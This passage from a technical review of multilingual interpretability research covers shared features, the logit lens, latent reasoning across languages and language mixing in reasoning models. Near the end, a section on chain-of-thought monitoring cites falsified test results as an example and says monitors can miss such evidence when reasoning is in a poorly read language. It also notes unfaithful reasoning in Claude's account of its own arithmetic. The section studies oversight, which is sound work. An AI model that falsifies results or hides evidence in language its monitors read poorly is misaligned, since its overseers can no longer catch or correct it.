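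Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to a language, while many in the middle layers were shared. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features in Haiku was more than twice that in a smaller model. The difference was especially large between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. Two models are too few to show that size caused the difference, since they may also differ in training data, but the result is evidence against the idea that larger models use their extra capacity to process each language separately.

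### Why English is the default output

The graphs also show a bias towards English in Haiku. The shared largeness features often have stronger direct connections to English words such as "large" than to words in other languages. Those words depend more on extra features that promote a specific word in a specific language.

Features that detect an English quotation mark promote "large" mainly indirectly, by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress it. One of those suppressed features raises the scores of words for "large" in Romance languages such as French and lowers them in other languages, especially English.

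A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could work:

| Contribution | Score for "large" | Score for *grand* |
|---|---|---|
| Shared largeness features | +3 | +1 |
| Romance-language feature | −2 | +3 |
| Total in a French prompt | 1 | 4 |
| Total in an English prompt, with the Romance-language feature off | 3 | 1 |

The model only has to keep the Romance-language feature off in the English prompt, but in the French prompt that feature has to outweigh the English word's initial advantage.

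This would also explain some of the English that the logit lens shows. Even in the French prompt, a reading taken after the largeness features have acted but before the Romance-language feature has would rank "large" above *grand*. The French features then have to raise *grand* above "large", but the model does not use the word "large" to find *grand*.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's middle layers use genuinely multilingual features, with English as the default output. Wendler and colleagues similarly describe a concept space that leans towards English, but Lindsey and colleagues place much of that lean in the connections from concepts to words. The detailed evidence for the English default comes from a handful of short prompts, so it may not reflect how Haiku handles longer or harder text.

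### Attention and unexplained error

In the antonym task, the graphs originally showed that smallness features led to largeness features but left out the central step, which is how the antonym features caused this. That step happens through attention, and the method copies attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues call this a counterexample to their own approach.

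Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly filled this gap. An attention head, one of the units that move information between positions, computes a score for how much one position should draw on another. If the hidden states at the two positions are sums of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{s,t} a_s a_t \left(v_s^\top W_{QK}\, v_t\right)$$

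Here $q$ is the position that receives the information, $k$ is the position it comes from, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions of the features, and $W_{QK}$ contains the head's weights. The full sum also has bias and error terms.

In the French prompt, a limited set of heads performed the step from small to large. When the researchers weakened the "opposite" features at the receiving position, the model stopped favouring *grand* and began to predict *petit* and near-synonyms such as *peu* and *faible*. Weakening features for adjectives at the other position had a similar but smaller effect. The test covered only French, so it doesn't show whether the same heads perform this step in English and Chinese.

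Error terms are a more general problem, because they contribute to the output but nobody can interpret them or trace where they come from. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request that was written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. Text in a low-resource language could cause a similar problem if the transcoder's training data included little of it.

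The published graphs are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their case studies from those. Even these case studies explain the model only if the transcoder uses the same mechanism as the model. Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effects of an intervention reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

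Other groups have since built their own versions of the method. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues across five organisations includes a graph of the same French prompt in Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B. They warn that an attribution graph traces a single run and may not reveal the general algorithm, and that transcoders can break up the geometry of a model's hidden states. Closeness is a geometric property, so this limits what a graph can show about whether a concept lies closer to English.

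Circuit tracing does not require the learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports similar results from replicating one of the Haiku case studies with the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Training with less English, or none

Haiku's training data is not public, so its graphs cannot show how the share of English affects the circuits. Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally. For each mixture, they trained a 12-layer model with 178 million parameters and a 4-layer model with 69 million. They also trained a 12-layer model on equal amounts of the other four languages, with no English.

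The larger models were trained on about 3.55 billion tokens each. When 90% of those were English, each of the other four languages had roughly 89 million. The researchers trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of text in all five languages. They also balanced the data for their transcoders so that the features would not be skewed towards the dominant language.

For each feature $f$, they calculated the share $p_\ell(f)$ of its active text sequences that were in language $\ell$. With $L$ languages, the feature's multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

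$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log L}\sum_{\ell} p_\ell(f) \log p_\ell(f)$$

A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, one split evenly between two of the five languages scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. The researchers gave more weight to features that were active more often and compared the scores across layers.

In every 12-layer model, the score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. The model without English showed the same rise and fall, peaking in layers 5 and 6.

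This pattern does not show that the shared space in the model without English is neutral. If the model used French words as its pivot, the features for those words would be active in all four languages and also score close to 1. The score measures how widely the model uses a feature, but not whether the feature lies closer to one language. A logit lens reading of this model could help settle the question.

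The attribution graphs matched the scores for content words. In sentences such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers had clusters of features shared by all five languages. For prepositions and articles, the clusters remained specific to each language, as expected from Schut and colleagues' results.

A few features near the output indicated the language. Each was active on 50–100% of the tokens in its language and took its input from early features and the tokens. Switching off one language's features and adding another's substantially raised the rank of the correct word in the new language. Making that word the top prediction usually required further changes or a search for the right intervention strength.

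The dominant language had fewer of these frequent features, both in the researchers' own models and in Llama-3.2-1B. In some graphs from the 90% English model, the late English cluster was missing. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't always rely on English for meaning. But the cluster would also be missing if the model wrote English by default, because it would then have little need for features that promote English.

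### Is sharing built into the architecture?

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is a "fundamental architectural property" of language models, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the claim. The original experiments support only the narrower conclusion that sharing does not depend on English.

Researchers would have to change the architecture and see whether sharing disappears before they could attribute sharing to it. Harrasse and colleagues mainly changed the training mixture. The only large difference in architecture was depth, which did affect the result. The 4-layer models had similar scores in every layer, and Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern needs a minimum model size. However, the 4-layer models were also trained on different text (simple stories translated into all five languages), so depth may not be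 the only reason.

Training could also produce sharing. A small network that has to predict five languages can save capacity by using one feature for the same idea in all of them, and every model in the study was under this pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku shows more sharing than a smaller model, which suggests that limited capacity is not the whole explanation. But Haiku also learned from multilingual text, so this result does not separate the effects of architecture and data.

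The study also included no model in which a language other than English was dominant. Zhao and colleagues examined one, a Chinese version of Llama, and found that it reasoned and retrieved knowledge mainly in Chinese, whatever the input language. As in Baichuan-2, the bias toward one language followed the training data, so the bias and the shared space may have different causes.

Five languages are a small sample, and all of them have plenty of text available. The results may not extend to a language with a few million tokens in a corpus of trillions.

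### Why other languages still do worse

A model can do better in some languages than others even if its middle layers are shared. Harrasse and colleagues found several reasons for this, the simplest being that a shared circuit can fail to activate. When they asked their models for the opposite of "men", the 90% English model's Arabic graph lacked a cluster of features for men and women that most other languages had. The cluster did appear in the Arabic graph of the 50% English model.

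Where models failed, a second circuit tended to copy "men" from the prompt. The researchers could correct the answers by strengthening the men-and-women cluster and weakening the copying circuit. But they searched a wide range of strengths, up to 30 in either direction. The corrections therefore show that these features can produce the right answer, but are weaker evidence that their low activation caused the error.

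Splitting words into tokens causes problems earlier in the network. Even with the balanced tokenizer, Arabic averaged 1.97 tokens per word and English 1.53. The researchers classified 89% of the Arabic fragments as meaningless, against 58% of the English ones. *Al-radar* ("the radar"), for example, became *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*. The layers up to layer 3 had to reassemble such words, and a weaker signal reached the shared clusters. When the model failed to complete "Football, cycling, baseball are all" in Arabic, strengthening the features for sports restored the correct answer.

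There were also problems near the output. The researchers gave separate copies of a model further training in Arabic, Chinese and German, then compared the features before and after. The largest changes were in the late layers, where the features that changed most became better at promoting words in the target language. Much of the improvement seems to have come from better connections between shared concepts and words, although the training also helped the early layers assemble Arabic and German words.

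### Neurons that languages share

Other researchers have looked for the same division between shared and language-specific parts in a model's neurons. Tang, Luo and colleagues, in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), measured how often each neuron was active in each language and selected those that favoured one or two. Switching off a language's neurons greatly reduced the model's ability to understand and write that language. So models rely on some language-specific parts, even though they share much of their processing across languages. These neurons seem to be of little use for transferring abilities from one language to another, according to *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025).

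Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared shared and language-specific neurons in 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They defined a neuron as a row or column of any of the model's weight matrices, and counted it as important for a language if setting it to zero consistently changed the output by more than a threshold.

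"Shared" neurons were those important in all six languages. A language's other important neurons were called "exclusive", a misleading name because such a neuron could be important in up to five languages. Each group made up about 0.3% of a model's neurons.

The researchers switched off each group and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

| Neurons switched off | Older models, such as LLaMA-1-7B and Qwen1.5 | Newer models, such as Qwen2.5 |
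|---|---|---|
| Random, in equal number | Little effect | Little effect |
| Exclusive | Serious damage | Serious damage |
| Shared | Damage similar to exclusive neurons | Far more damage, often by several orders of magnitude |

They summarised the difference for each language $\ell$ as the damage per shared neuron divided by the damage per exclusive neuron:

$$\text{Imp}^{\ell} = \frac{\Delta \text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{shared}} \,/\, |N_{\text{shared}}|}{\Delta \text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}} \,/\, |N^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}}|}$$

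A ratio of 1 means shared and exclusive neurons matter equally. The ratio tended to rise from one generation of models to the next, along with multilingual performance. The number of shared neurons relative to exclusive ones also rose, and among models of the same family and similar size, this relative number had an average correlation of 0.92 with multilingual performance. Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models develop a core of neurons for abstract thought that is not specific to any language.

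An enormous rise in perplexity after removing the shared neurons is at least as consistent with a general breakdown as with a loss of abstract thought, because of how the neurons were selected. A neuron with a very large effect on the output will pass the threshold in all six languages, while one with a modest effect may pass in only some. The shared group will therefore tend to contain the neurons with the largest effects, whatever they do. Some may keep the hidden states within a workable range, for example, and removing them would ruin predictions in every language without removing any particular concept.

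A training experiment indicates more directly what the groups contribute. Chen and colleagues trained only selected neurons in three Llama models, using general text in several languages, and then tested the models on school mathematics in five languages other than English. Training the exclusive neurons raised average accuracy by 4.2 points in the 1-billion-parameter model, 3.6 in the 3-billion model and 4.0 in the 8-billion model. Training the same number of random neurons changed it by −0.6 to 1.0 points.

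The researchers expected exclusive neurons to be the best target mainly in the 8-billion-parameter model, because they thought its shared neurons were already well trained. But the gains were almost the same at every model size. The training text contained no special reasoning material, so much of the models' weakness in non-English mathematics may come from how they handle the language of the problem rather than from their reasoning.

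## Does multi-step reasoning follow an English-like path?

Most of the evidence so far comes from prompts with one-word answers. A mathematical word problem requires a chain of intermediate results, which a model might represent differently from the nouns in a translation exercise. Reasoning models also write out their steps, so researchers studying the hidden computation have to separate it from the written steps.

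### How early can a model give the answer?

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* describes an experiment that cuts models' written reasoning short. The researchers used three Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The models worked on the 250 school problems in MGSM and much harder problems from a US mathematics competition (AIME), both in 11 languages. A short prefix made them reason in the language of the question. The researchers then kept only the start of the reasoning, for example the first 10% or 20% of its sentences, and made the model answer immediately. If the model answers correctly before the answer has appeared in the text, this suggests that it worked out the rest internally.

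The researchers summarise this in a latent reasoning score:

$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

Here $a(r)$ is the accuracy when the model is given a fraction $r$ of its reasoning, and $g(r)$ is the share of those correct answers that already appear in that text. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter model on MGSM. The last column is the score divided by the average accuracy.

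| Language | Average accuracy over all cut-offs | Latent reasoning score | Correct answers not yet in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 | 76% |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 | 67% |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 77% |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% |

Without any written reasoning, the model's first attempt was right about 20% of the time in English, French and Chinese. On the competition problems, its score fell to 0.06 in English and 0.00 in Swahili, so it could rarely solve them without writing out the steps.

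The researchers conclude that latent reasoning is much weaker in low-resource languages, but the last column suggests a different explanation. When the model solves a Swahili problem, the answer is missing from the visible text at least as often as when it solves an English one. Its Swahili score is low because it solves fewer problems at every cut-off. This could be because it often misunderstands the question, rather than because it is worse at computing ahead of the text.

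Memory explains some of the early answers, but probably not most of them. The researchers took problems that the model had solved without written reasoning and changed one number in each. The 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 32% of the English problems and 37% of the Swahili ones. These figures are slightly too high, because about a tenth of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. When the researchers reworded the problems without changing their meaning, the model solved 81% in English and 83% in Swahili.

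### Similar to English, or through English?

The researchers also used the logit lens to track the correct answer's rank across layers. Within each model, the rank curves were much the same in every language. But the answers were numbers, which are written the same way in all 11 languages, so these curves can't show whether English was involved. A model with a separate pathway for each language might also reach the right digits at the same depth.

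The researchers then compared hidden states at the end of the shortened reasoning with the corresponding English states. The states for high-resource languages, including Russian and Chinese, which use other scripts, were the most similar to the English ones. Those for Japanese and Telugu were less similar. The researchers interpret this as a sign of an "English-centered latent reasoning pathway".

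A path common to all languages could produce the same pattern. Suppose that the hidden state for language $\ell$ is a common part $c$ plus a deviation $d_\ell$, and that all these parts are perpendicular. The cosine similarity between two languages is then

$$\cos(h_\ell, h_m) = q_\ell\, q_m, \qquad q_\ell = \frac{|c|}{\sqrt{|c|^2 + |d_\ell|^2}}$$

where $q_\ell$ is close to 1 if the common part dominates. With invented values of 0.95 for English, 0.90 for German, 0.80 for Thai and 0.60 for Swahili, German has a similarity of 0.86 to English and 0.72 to Thai. Swahili has a similarity of 0.57 to English and 0.54 to German. Every language is closest to English, and high-resource languages are closer than low-resource ones, although none of them passes through English. English just has the smallest deviation, as we might expect of the language with the most training text.

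Similarities between non-English languages could help distinguish the two accounts. If each language's state were the English state plus an independent deviation, the similarity between German and Thai would equal the product of their similarities to English. In this example the product is $0.855 \times 0.76 = 0.65$, below the 0.72 that the common path gives. Researchers would first have to remove the large component that all hidden states share, because it inflates every cosine similarity.

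The results for Swahili also count against a universal route through English. The model's Swahili states were less similar to English, whether or not it solved the problem, and relatively more similar to other languages. If the model relied on English to make up for a poorly learned language, it should follow English most closely in Swahili. Thai states were closer to English when the model succeeded, which could mean that success depends on following a common path, but the researchers made no interventions to test this. The problems it solved were also probably easier, and easy problems may produce more similar states in any two languages.

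### Shared and separate routes in two-hop questions

Interventions on questions that combine two facts provide more direct evidence. To name the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, a model has to connect Laver to Australia and Australia to Canberra. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on such questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They kept only questions for which the model could state each fact separately in the question's language.

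Even so, Llama answered only 35% of the combined questions correctly in English, 35% in Korean and 30% in Chinese, so most of its difficulty in combining facts has little to do with working in another language.

Kim and colleagues then searched for attention heads that carry the intermediate answer, Australia, to the end of the prompt. They looked for heads that mattered when the model had to infer Australia but not when the prompt supplied it. Heads that ranked highly in all five languages formed a shared group. They set these aside and selected further heads for each language other than English.

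| Measure | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared heads, out of 5,120 | 70 | 42 |
| Additional heads for each language | 8–31 | 28–87 |
| Increase in loss without the shared heads | 1.68–2.07 | 0.84–1.15 |
| Increase in loss without a language's own heads | 0.08–0.33 | 0.50–0.93 |
| Failures corrected by doubling the shared heads' output | 37–52% | 12–35% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, so an increase of 2.07 means this probability typically falls to about an eighth of its previous value. Disabling the same number of random heads raised the loss by at most 0.053. The last row covers questions the model answered correctly in English but not in the other language. Doubling the output of random heads corrected only about 10% of these in Llama and 5% in Qwen.

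The models evidently use both shared and language-specific routes, in different proportions. Llama depends mainly on the shared heads, but in Qwen, disabling the Chinese heads did almost as much damage to Chinese answers as disabling the shared ones (0.93 against 1.02). The heads selected for different languages hardly overlapped, partly because the researchers had already removed the heads that all five languages use.

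These results don't show that the shared route is English, since the heads could carry AUSTRALIA in a form that isn't specific to any language. The prompts also spelled the starting name in English in every language, which could make processing look more uniform, although Kim and colleagues report that translating the names made little difference. Correcting a Korean answer also doesn't show that the original problem was specific to Korean, because Llama fails about two-thirds of the English questions too. Strengthening the shared heads may compensate for a general weakness in combining facts. Doubling their output on the failed English questions would test this.

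### Do larger models work in the language of the prompt?

In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) argue that larger models move away from the shared space and that this makes their answers inconsistent across languages. They tested Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on the same multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages.

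The smallest Qwen model averaged 52% on reading comprehension. When it answered a question correctly in one language, it also got that question right in another language 60% of the time. This figure would be 52% if its answers in different languages were unrelated, so success in one language only weakly predicted success in another. Larger models were more accurate, but their consistency improved little given their size.

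Lim and colleagues used the lens to compare the probability of each answer in the prompt's language with the probability of its English translation. The English version was more probable in the middle layers of the smaller models. In Gemma 2 27B, the version in the prompt's language was more probable from layer 22 on. In languages where the models favored English less, their answers were generally less accurate and agreed less with their answers in other languages, though this link was weaker in larger models.

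Gemma-2-27B is also the model in which Schut and colleagues found the most routing through English, at 71% of Mandarin words. The difference may come from the prompts. Lim and colleagues listed the answer choices in the language of the question, so a model could make those words more likely by copying them, but the prompt didn't contain the English translations. A larger model may simply identify earlier which text to copy.

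Tokenization could also produce the link between leaning toward English and accuracy. The researchers averaged probabilities over the tokens of an answer, feeding in the earlier tokens each time. When a word is split into many tokens, the later ones are easy to predict from the first, which raises the average. Tokenizers tend to split words most in languages that models handle poorly. Those languages could therefore seem to lean away from English and also have low accuracy, without one causing the other.

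Steering avoids the problem of reading words from the middle layers. For each language, Lim and colleagues averaged the difference between the hidden states for 50 English questions and their translations, then added that average to the hidden states at the end of new prompts. This made Gemma 2 2B more accurate and more consistent with its English answers, while steering in the opposite direction made it worse. Larger models gained less, and greater consistency could lower the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 32B. Small models evidently benefit from states that resemble those for English questions, but the steering vector may include more than language, such as how well the model understood the question.

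### Does a consistent internal language improve accuracy?

If switching between languages disrupts a model's reasoning, accuracy should be highest when one language leads throughout the middle layers. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tests this on Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and LLM-jp-3. The researchers asked for one-token answers to questions about translation and about particular countries. To disturb the model's internal language, they inserted English, Japanese or Chinese text before each question, filling 20% to 100% of the model's maximum input length.

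They scored each candidate language $v$ by how much the lens reading changed between neighbouring layers:

$$\text{Score}(v) = \frac{\sum_l w_l(v)\, \text{KL}_{l,l+1}}{\sum_l w_l(v)}, \qquad w_l(v) = P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v}$$

The sums include only layers $l$ after which some language other than $v$ leads. $P_{l,v}$ is the probability of language $v$ at layer $l$, and $\text{KL}_{l,l+1}$ measures how much the lens's token probabilities change between layers $l$ and $l+1$. The model's overall score is its lowest score for any language, and lower scores mean greater consistency. If consistency helped, the score should have a strong negative correlation with accuracy.

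The correlations ranged from −1.0 to 0.98. LLM-jp-3 often fitted the prediction, but Gemma 3 often showed the opposite pattern. When the English text placed before English questions about countries grew from 20% to 100% of the maximum length, Gemma 3's accuracy fell from 29% to 12%, while its score stayed at about 0.02. The researchers conclude that a model doesn't always need a consistent internal language to perform well.

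The individual correlations are weak evidence either way. The correlations for the questions about countries use only five text lengths, and a longer irrelevant text can reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to language. The score also measures the size of the changes between layers, not how many times the leading language switches. The questions needed only one token to answer, so consistency could still matter in longer problems, where an early mistake affects every later step.

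### Understanding, reasoning and expressing the answer

A model that gives a wrong answer in Swahili may have misunderstood the question, reasoned badly, or worked out the answer and failed to express it. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) links understanding, reasoning and expression to different layers. In Qwen3-32B, translations of the same prompt had very similar hidden states from layer 6 to layer 55. The lens favoured the output language over English only after layer 55. Tamo and colleagues describe the middle layers as where the model reasons, but they infer this from the lens and the similarities. The states would look just as similar if these layers only stored the meaning of the question.

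They also found that a model can succeed at one stage and fail at another. When the instructions were in English but the question was not, Qwen3-32B solved 57% of the MGSM problems but answered in the language of the question only 7% of the time. Whether that counts as a failure is partly a matter of interpretation, since answering in the language of the instructions is reasonable. On reading questions written entirely in one language, BLOOM-7.1B used the right language 98% of the time but scored only 4% for content.

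Tamo and colleagues then trained only Qwen's last two layers, using business questions with written reasoning in the language of the question. On the same MGSM test, the share of answers in the right language rose to 99% and accuracy to 85%. The middle layers had not changed, so they must already have been able to support correct answers to many of the questions the model had got wrong. The training may also have improved the written steps, which would give those layers better input as the reasoning continued.

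Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, estimated how much each stage contributes. Their models wrote most of their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. The researchers removed failures of understanding by putting a correct English translation of the question at the start of the reasoning, and failures of expression by taking the answer from the reasoning instead of the final reply.

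On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili. The Swahili score rose to 88.0% with the translation, 31.7% with the answer taken from the reasoning, and 90.1% with both. Kang and colleagues define the contribution of understanding as the average gain from the translation, with and without the other change:

$$\phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(88.0 - 29.3) + (90.1 - 31.7)\bigr] \approx 58.6 \text{ points}$$

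They calculate expression's contribution the same way, treat negative values as zero, and attribute the rest of the gap to reasoning. Applying this method to their published accuracies gives the following shares for four languages.

| Language | Gap to English (points) | Understanding | Reasoning | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 67.2 | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| Telugu | 26.6 | 68% | 27% | 5% |
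| Japanese | 11.2 | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| German | 8.5 | 22% | 78% | 0% |

In Swahili, the model can solve most of the problems when it understands them. The reasoning share is less certain because it includes every error that the two changes did not correct. The German gap is also small, about 11 of the 125 problems. Larger models misunderstood problems less often. Qwen3-14B scored 73.3% in Swahili without help and 92.0% with the translation.

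The models were already reasoning in English text, so these results concern an explicit pivot and are only weak evidence for an implicit one.

Expression contributed little here because the answers to mathematics problems are numbers. It matters much more in single-word translation, where the model must produce a word in the target language. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* reports tests of Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B translating Spanish, Hindi and Telugu words into 36 languages. The researchers counted a wrong output as a failure of expression when the lens had found the right word in another language before the last layer. These cases made up more than half of the failures for 65% of Aya's language pairs and 78% of Llama's. They made up 91% of Llama's failures from Spanish to Marathi.

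When the source language was Telugu, Aya usually failed earlier. The lens found the right word in any language for only 25% of the Telugu words, compared with 85% of the Spanish ones. English accounted for 31% of the correct words in the middle layers of Aya and 49% in Llama. The test counted a concept as found if the right word appeared in any of dozens of languages at any of several layers. This is lenient, so the share of failures attributed to expression may be too high.

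Questions that draw on several documents demand more reasoning. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave models two documents, one identifying an actress and the other naming her government post, and asked which post the actress had held. They also asked each half of the question separately. When both documents were in the language of the question, Gemma-3-27B answered both halves correctly in 3–18% of the cases where it got the full question wrong. When the languages differed, the range was 5–11%. Except in Russian, mixing languages didn't increase the share of errors that came from failing to combine known facts.

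The language of the document containing the final answer mattered most. Changing it lowered the average score across models by 8.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for the document that identified the actress. The score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. For English questions, using documents in other languages lowered Gemma's score by 5.3 points with two steps and 9.6 points with four, as we would expect if errors accumulate.

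Gemma also answered some full questions correctly after getting the first half wrong. For Chinese questions, these cases made up 16% of the correct answers when everything was in Chinese and 33% when the documents were in mixed languages. The first document still affected these answers, and adding documents on similar topics made the model much less accurate. Gemma may have identified the actress internally but been unable to write her name correctly in Chinese. If so, the intermediate steps a model states when asked can show less than it has worked out, especially when the evidence and the question are in different languages.

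## Can overseers rely on reasoning written in different languages?

A chain of thought helps an overseer only if the text contains evidence of what the model is doing and the monitor recognises it. The monitor may be a person or another model. For a harmful act such as falsifying test results, the chance of catching it from the written reasoning is roughly

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{evidence in text}) \times P(\text{monitor recognises it} \mid \text{evidence in text})$$

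More faithful reasoning is more likely to contain evidence of a problem, but a monitor may miss that evidence if it reads the language poorly. A monitor can therefore catch fewer problems in a language where the reasoning is more faithful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that English reasoning contains evidence of a problem 60% of the time and the monitor recognises it in 90% of those cases. The monitor then catches 54% of problems. If Yoruba reasoning contains evidence 80% of the time but the monitor recognises it in only half of those cases, it catches 40%.

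### Can French reasoning be faithful if the middle layers look English?

A model solving a problem about apples might write *il reste sept pommes* ("seven apples are left"), and a logit lens might show "seven" in the middle layers just before the model writes *sept*. The sentence can still be faithful to the calculation behind the answer, because both words stand for the same number. Similarly, a pocket calculator works in binary but displays its results accurately in decimal.

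The French words also become part of the computation, because once the model has written *sept*, every later forward pass takes that token as input. If a researcher changed it to *huit* ("eight") and the final answer changed to match, that would show the answer depends on the French text, whatever language the middle layers resembled.

English-like layers would be a problem for oversight if the conversion into French lost or altered something important. This is more likely in languages that a model writes poorly. In the word-translation tests of *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, when the model failed to produce the right word in the target language, its middle layers often contained that word in some language. Reasoning written in English can also be unfaithful. Claude explained in English that it had carried the one, but it had added the numbers differently.

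### Which language do models write in?

Reasoning models often write in English or Chinese even when the user asks for another language. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 370 mathematics and science questions in 11 languages and told them which language to reason in. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, followed this instruction on only 46% of the competition problems. When the question and the requested reasoning language were both French, it wrote in English 97% of the time. When both were Japanese, it wrote mostly in Chinese. The full R1, with 671 billion parameters, had the same problem with French.

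Yet the same model almost always reasoned in Russian when told to. French has plenty of training text too, so the total amount of text in a language can't explain the difference. Qi and colleagues suspect the cause is the examples of reasoning the models learned from, because when the models reasoned in a language they weren't asked to use, it was nearly always English or Chinese.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found an even stronger preference in Qwen3-32B. They gave it general-knowledge questions in 15 languages and asked it to reason in the language of the question. It wrote 95% of its sentences in that language when the question was in English, 81% when it was in Chinese and 70% when it was in Arabic, but at most 5% for any of the other 12 languages.

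Models are much more likely to reason in the requested language when the instruction is written as the opening words of their reasoning. Qi and colleagues began the reasoning with a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in German", translated into German, and let the model continue. The 32-billion-parameter model then used the requested language on 98% of the competition problems.

### Why models mix languages

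Some models also switch languages partway through their reasoning. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted switches between English and Chinese on 500 mathematics problems, each given to the models in both languages. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, switched at least once on 77.4% of the Chinese problems but only 0.6% of the English ones. Its Chinese reasoning was still mostly Chinese, with 4.3% of the tokens in English.

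Many of the switches seemed to have a practical reason. "Undefined" takes one token, while each of the two usual Chinese equivalents takes two and is more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms, such as "Pythagorean identity", and for stock phrases, such as "Final Answer". When it was stuck, it sometimes switched to English entirely, but often still failed to solve the problem.

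Li and colleagues attribute the mixing to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model generates many solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The reward doesn't require the reasoning to stay in one language. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without this training, switched languages on only 8.8% of the Chinese problems. The researchers also tracked a small model during reinforcement learning and found that it mixed languages more as training continued, and that its mixed solutions tended to score higher than single-language solutions to the same problem.

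DeepSeek's models fit this explanation less well. R1, which was rewarded for staying in one language, switched languages on 27.1% of the Chinese problems, compared with 10.9% for R1-Zero, which had no such reward. DeepSeek had reported more switching in R1-Zero than in R1. Li and colleagues say the discrepancy may be due to their always taking the model's most likely next token instead of sampling. They call their conclusion about reinforcement learning preliminary because the models they compared also differed in other stages of training.

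To test whether mixing languages helps, they blocked English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a net loss of 28 of the 500 problems. But accuracy rose when they did the same with fill-in questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination. They suggest that the model is better at such questions in Chinese but has a tendency to switch to English, which usually helps.

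Blocking tokens can itself lower accuracy, since it forces the model to continue with words it would not have chosen, so the 5.6 points may overstate how much mixing helps. The researchers also used a small network to predict from the hidden states whether a switch would help, and blocked or forced switches accordingly. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on the mathematics problems and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions, though the gains varied considerably between five random splits of the data. The Gaokao result makes mixing look less like the deliberate strategy Li and colleagues describe and more like a learned habit that helps on only some problems.

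### Rewards for staying in one language

Mixed reasoning is harder for many users to read, so developers have trained models to avoid it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward equal to the share of words in the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

A 1,000-word Chinese chain of thought containing 50 English words would score 0.95. DeepSeek added this score directly to the reward for the answer.

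DeepSeek tested the language reward's effect by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the language of the reasoning consistent, while the model trained without it gradually mixed languages more. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people preferred the more readable text. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) cites Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, as another model that lost little performance when trained with a language reward and a small amount of multilingual data.

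Other researchers attach the language reward to the answer in different ways, which changes what a model can earn.

| Design | Wrong answer, requested language | Correct answer, another language |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1: add the share of words in the target language | Earns the language reward | Keeps the reward for the answer |
| *GRPO Beyond English*: pay a language bonus only for correct answers | Earns nothing | Keeps the reward for the answer, loses the bonus |
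| *LANG*: require the correct answer, format and language together | Earns nothing | Earns nothing |

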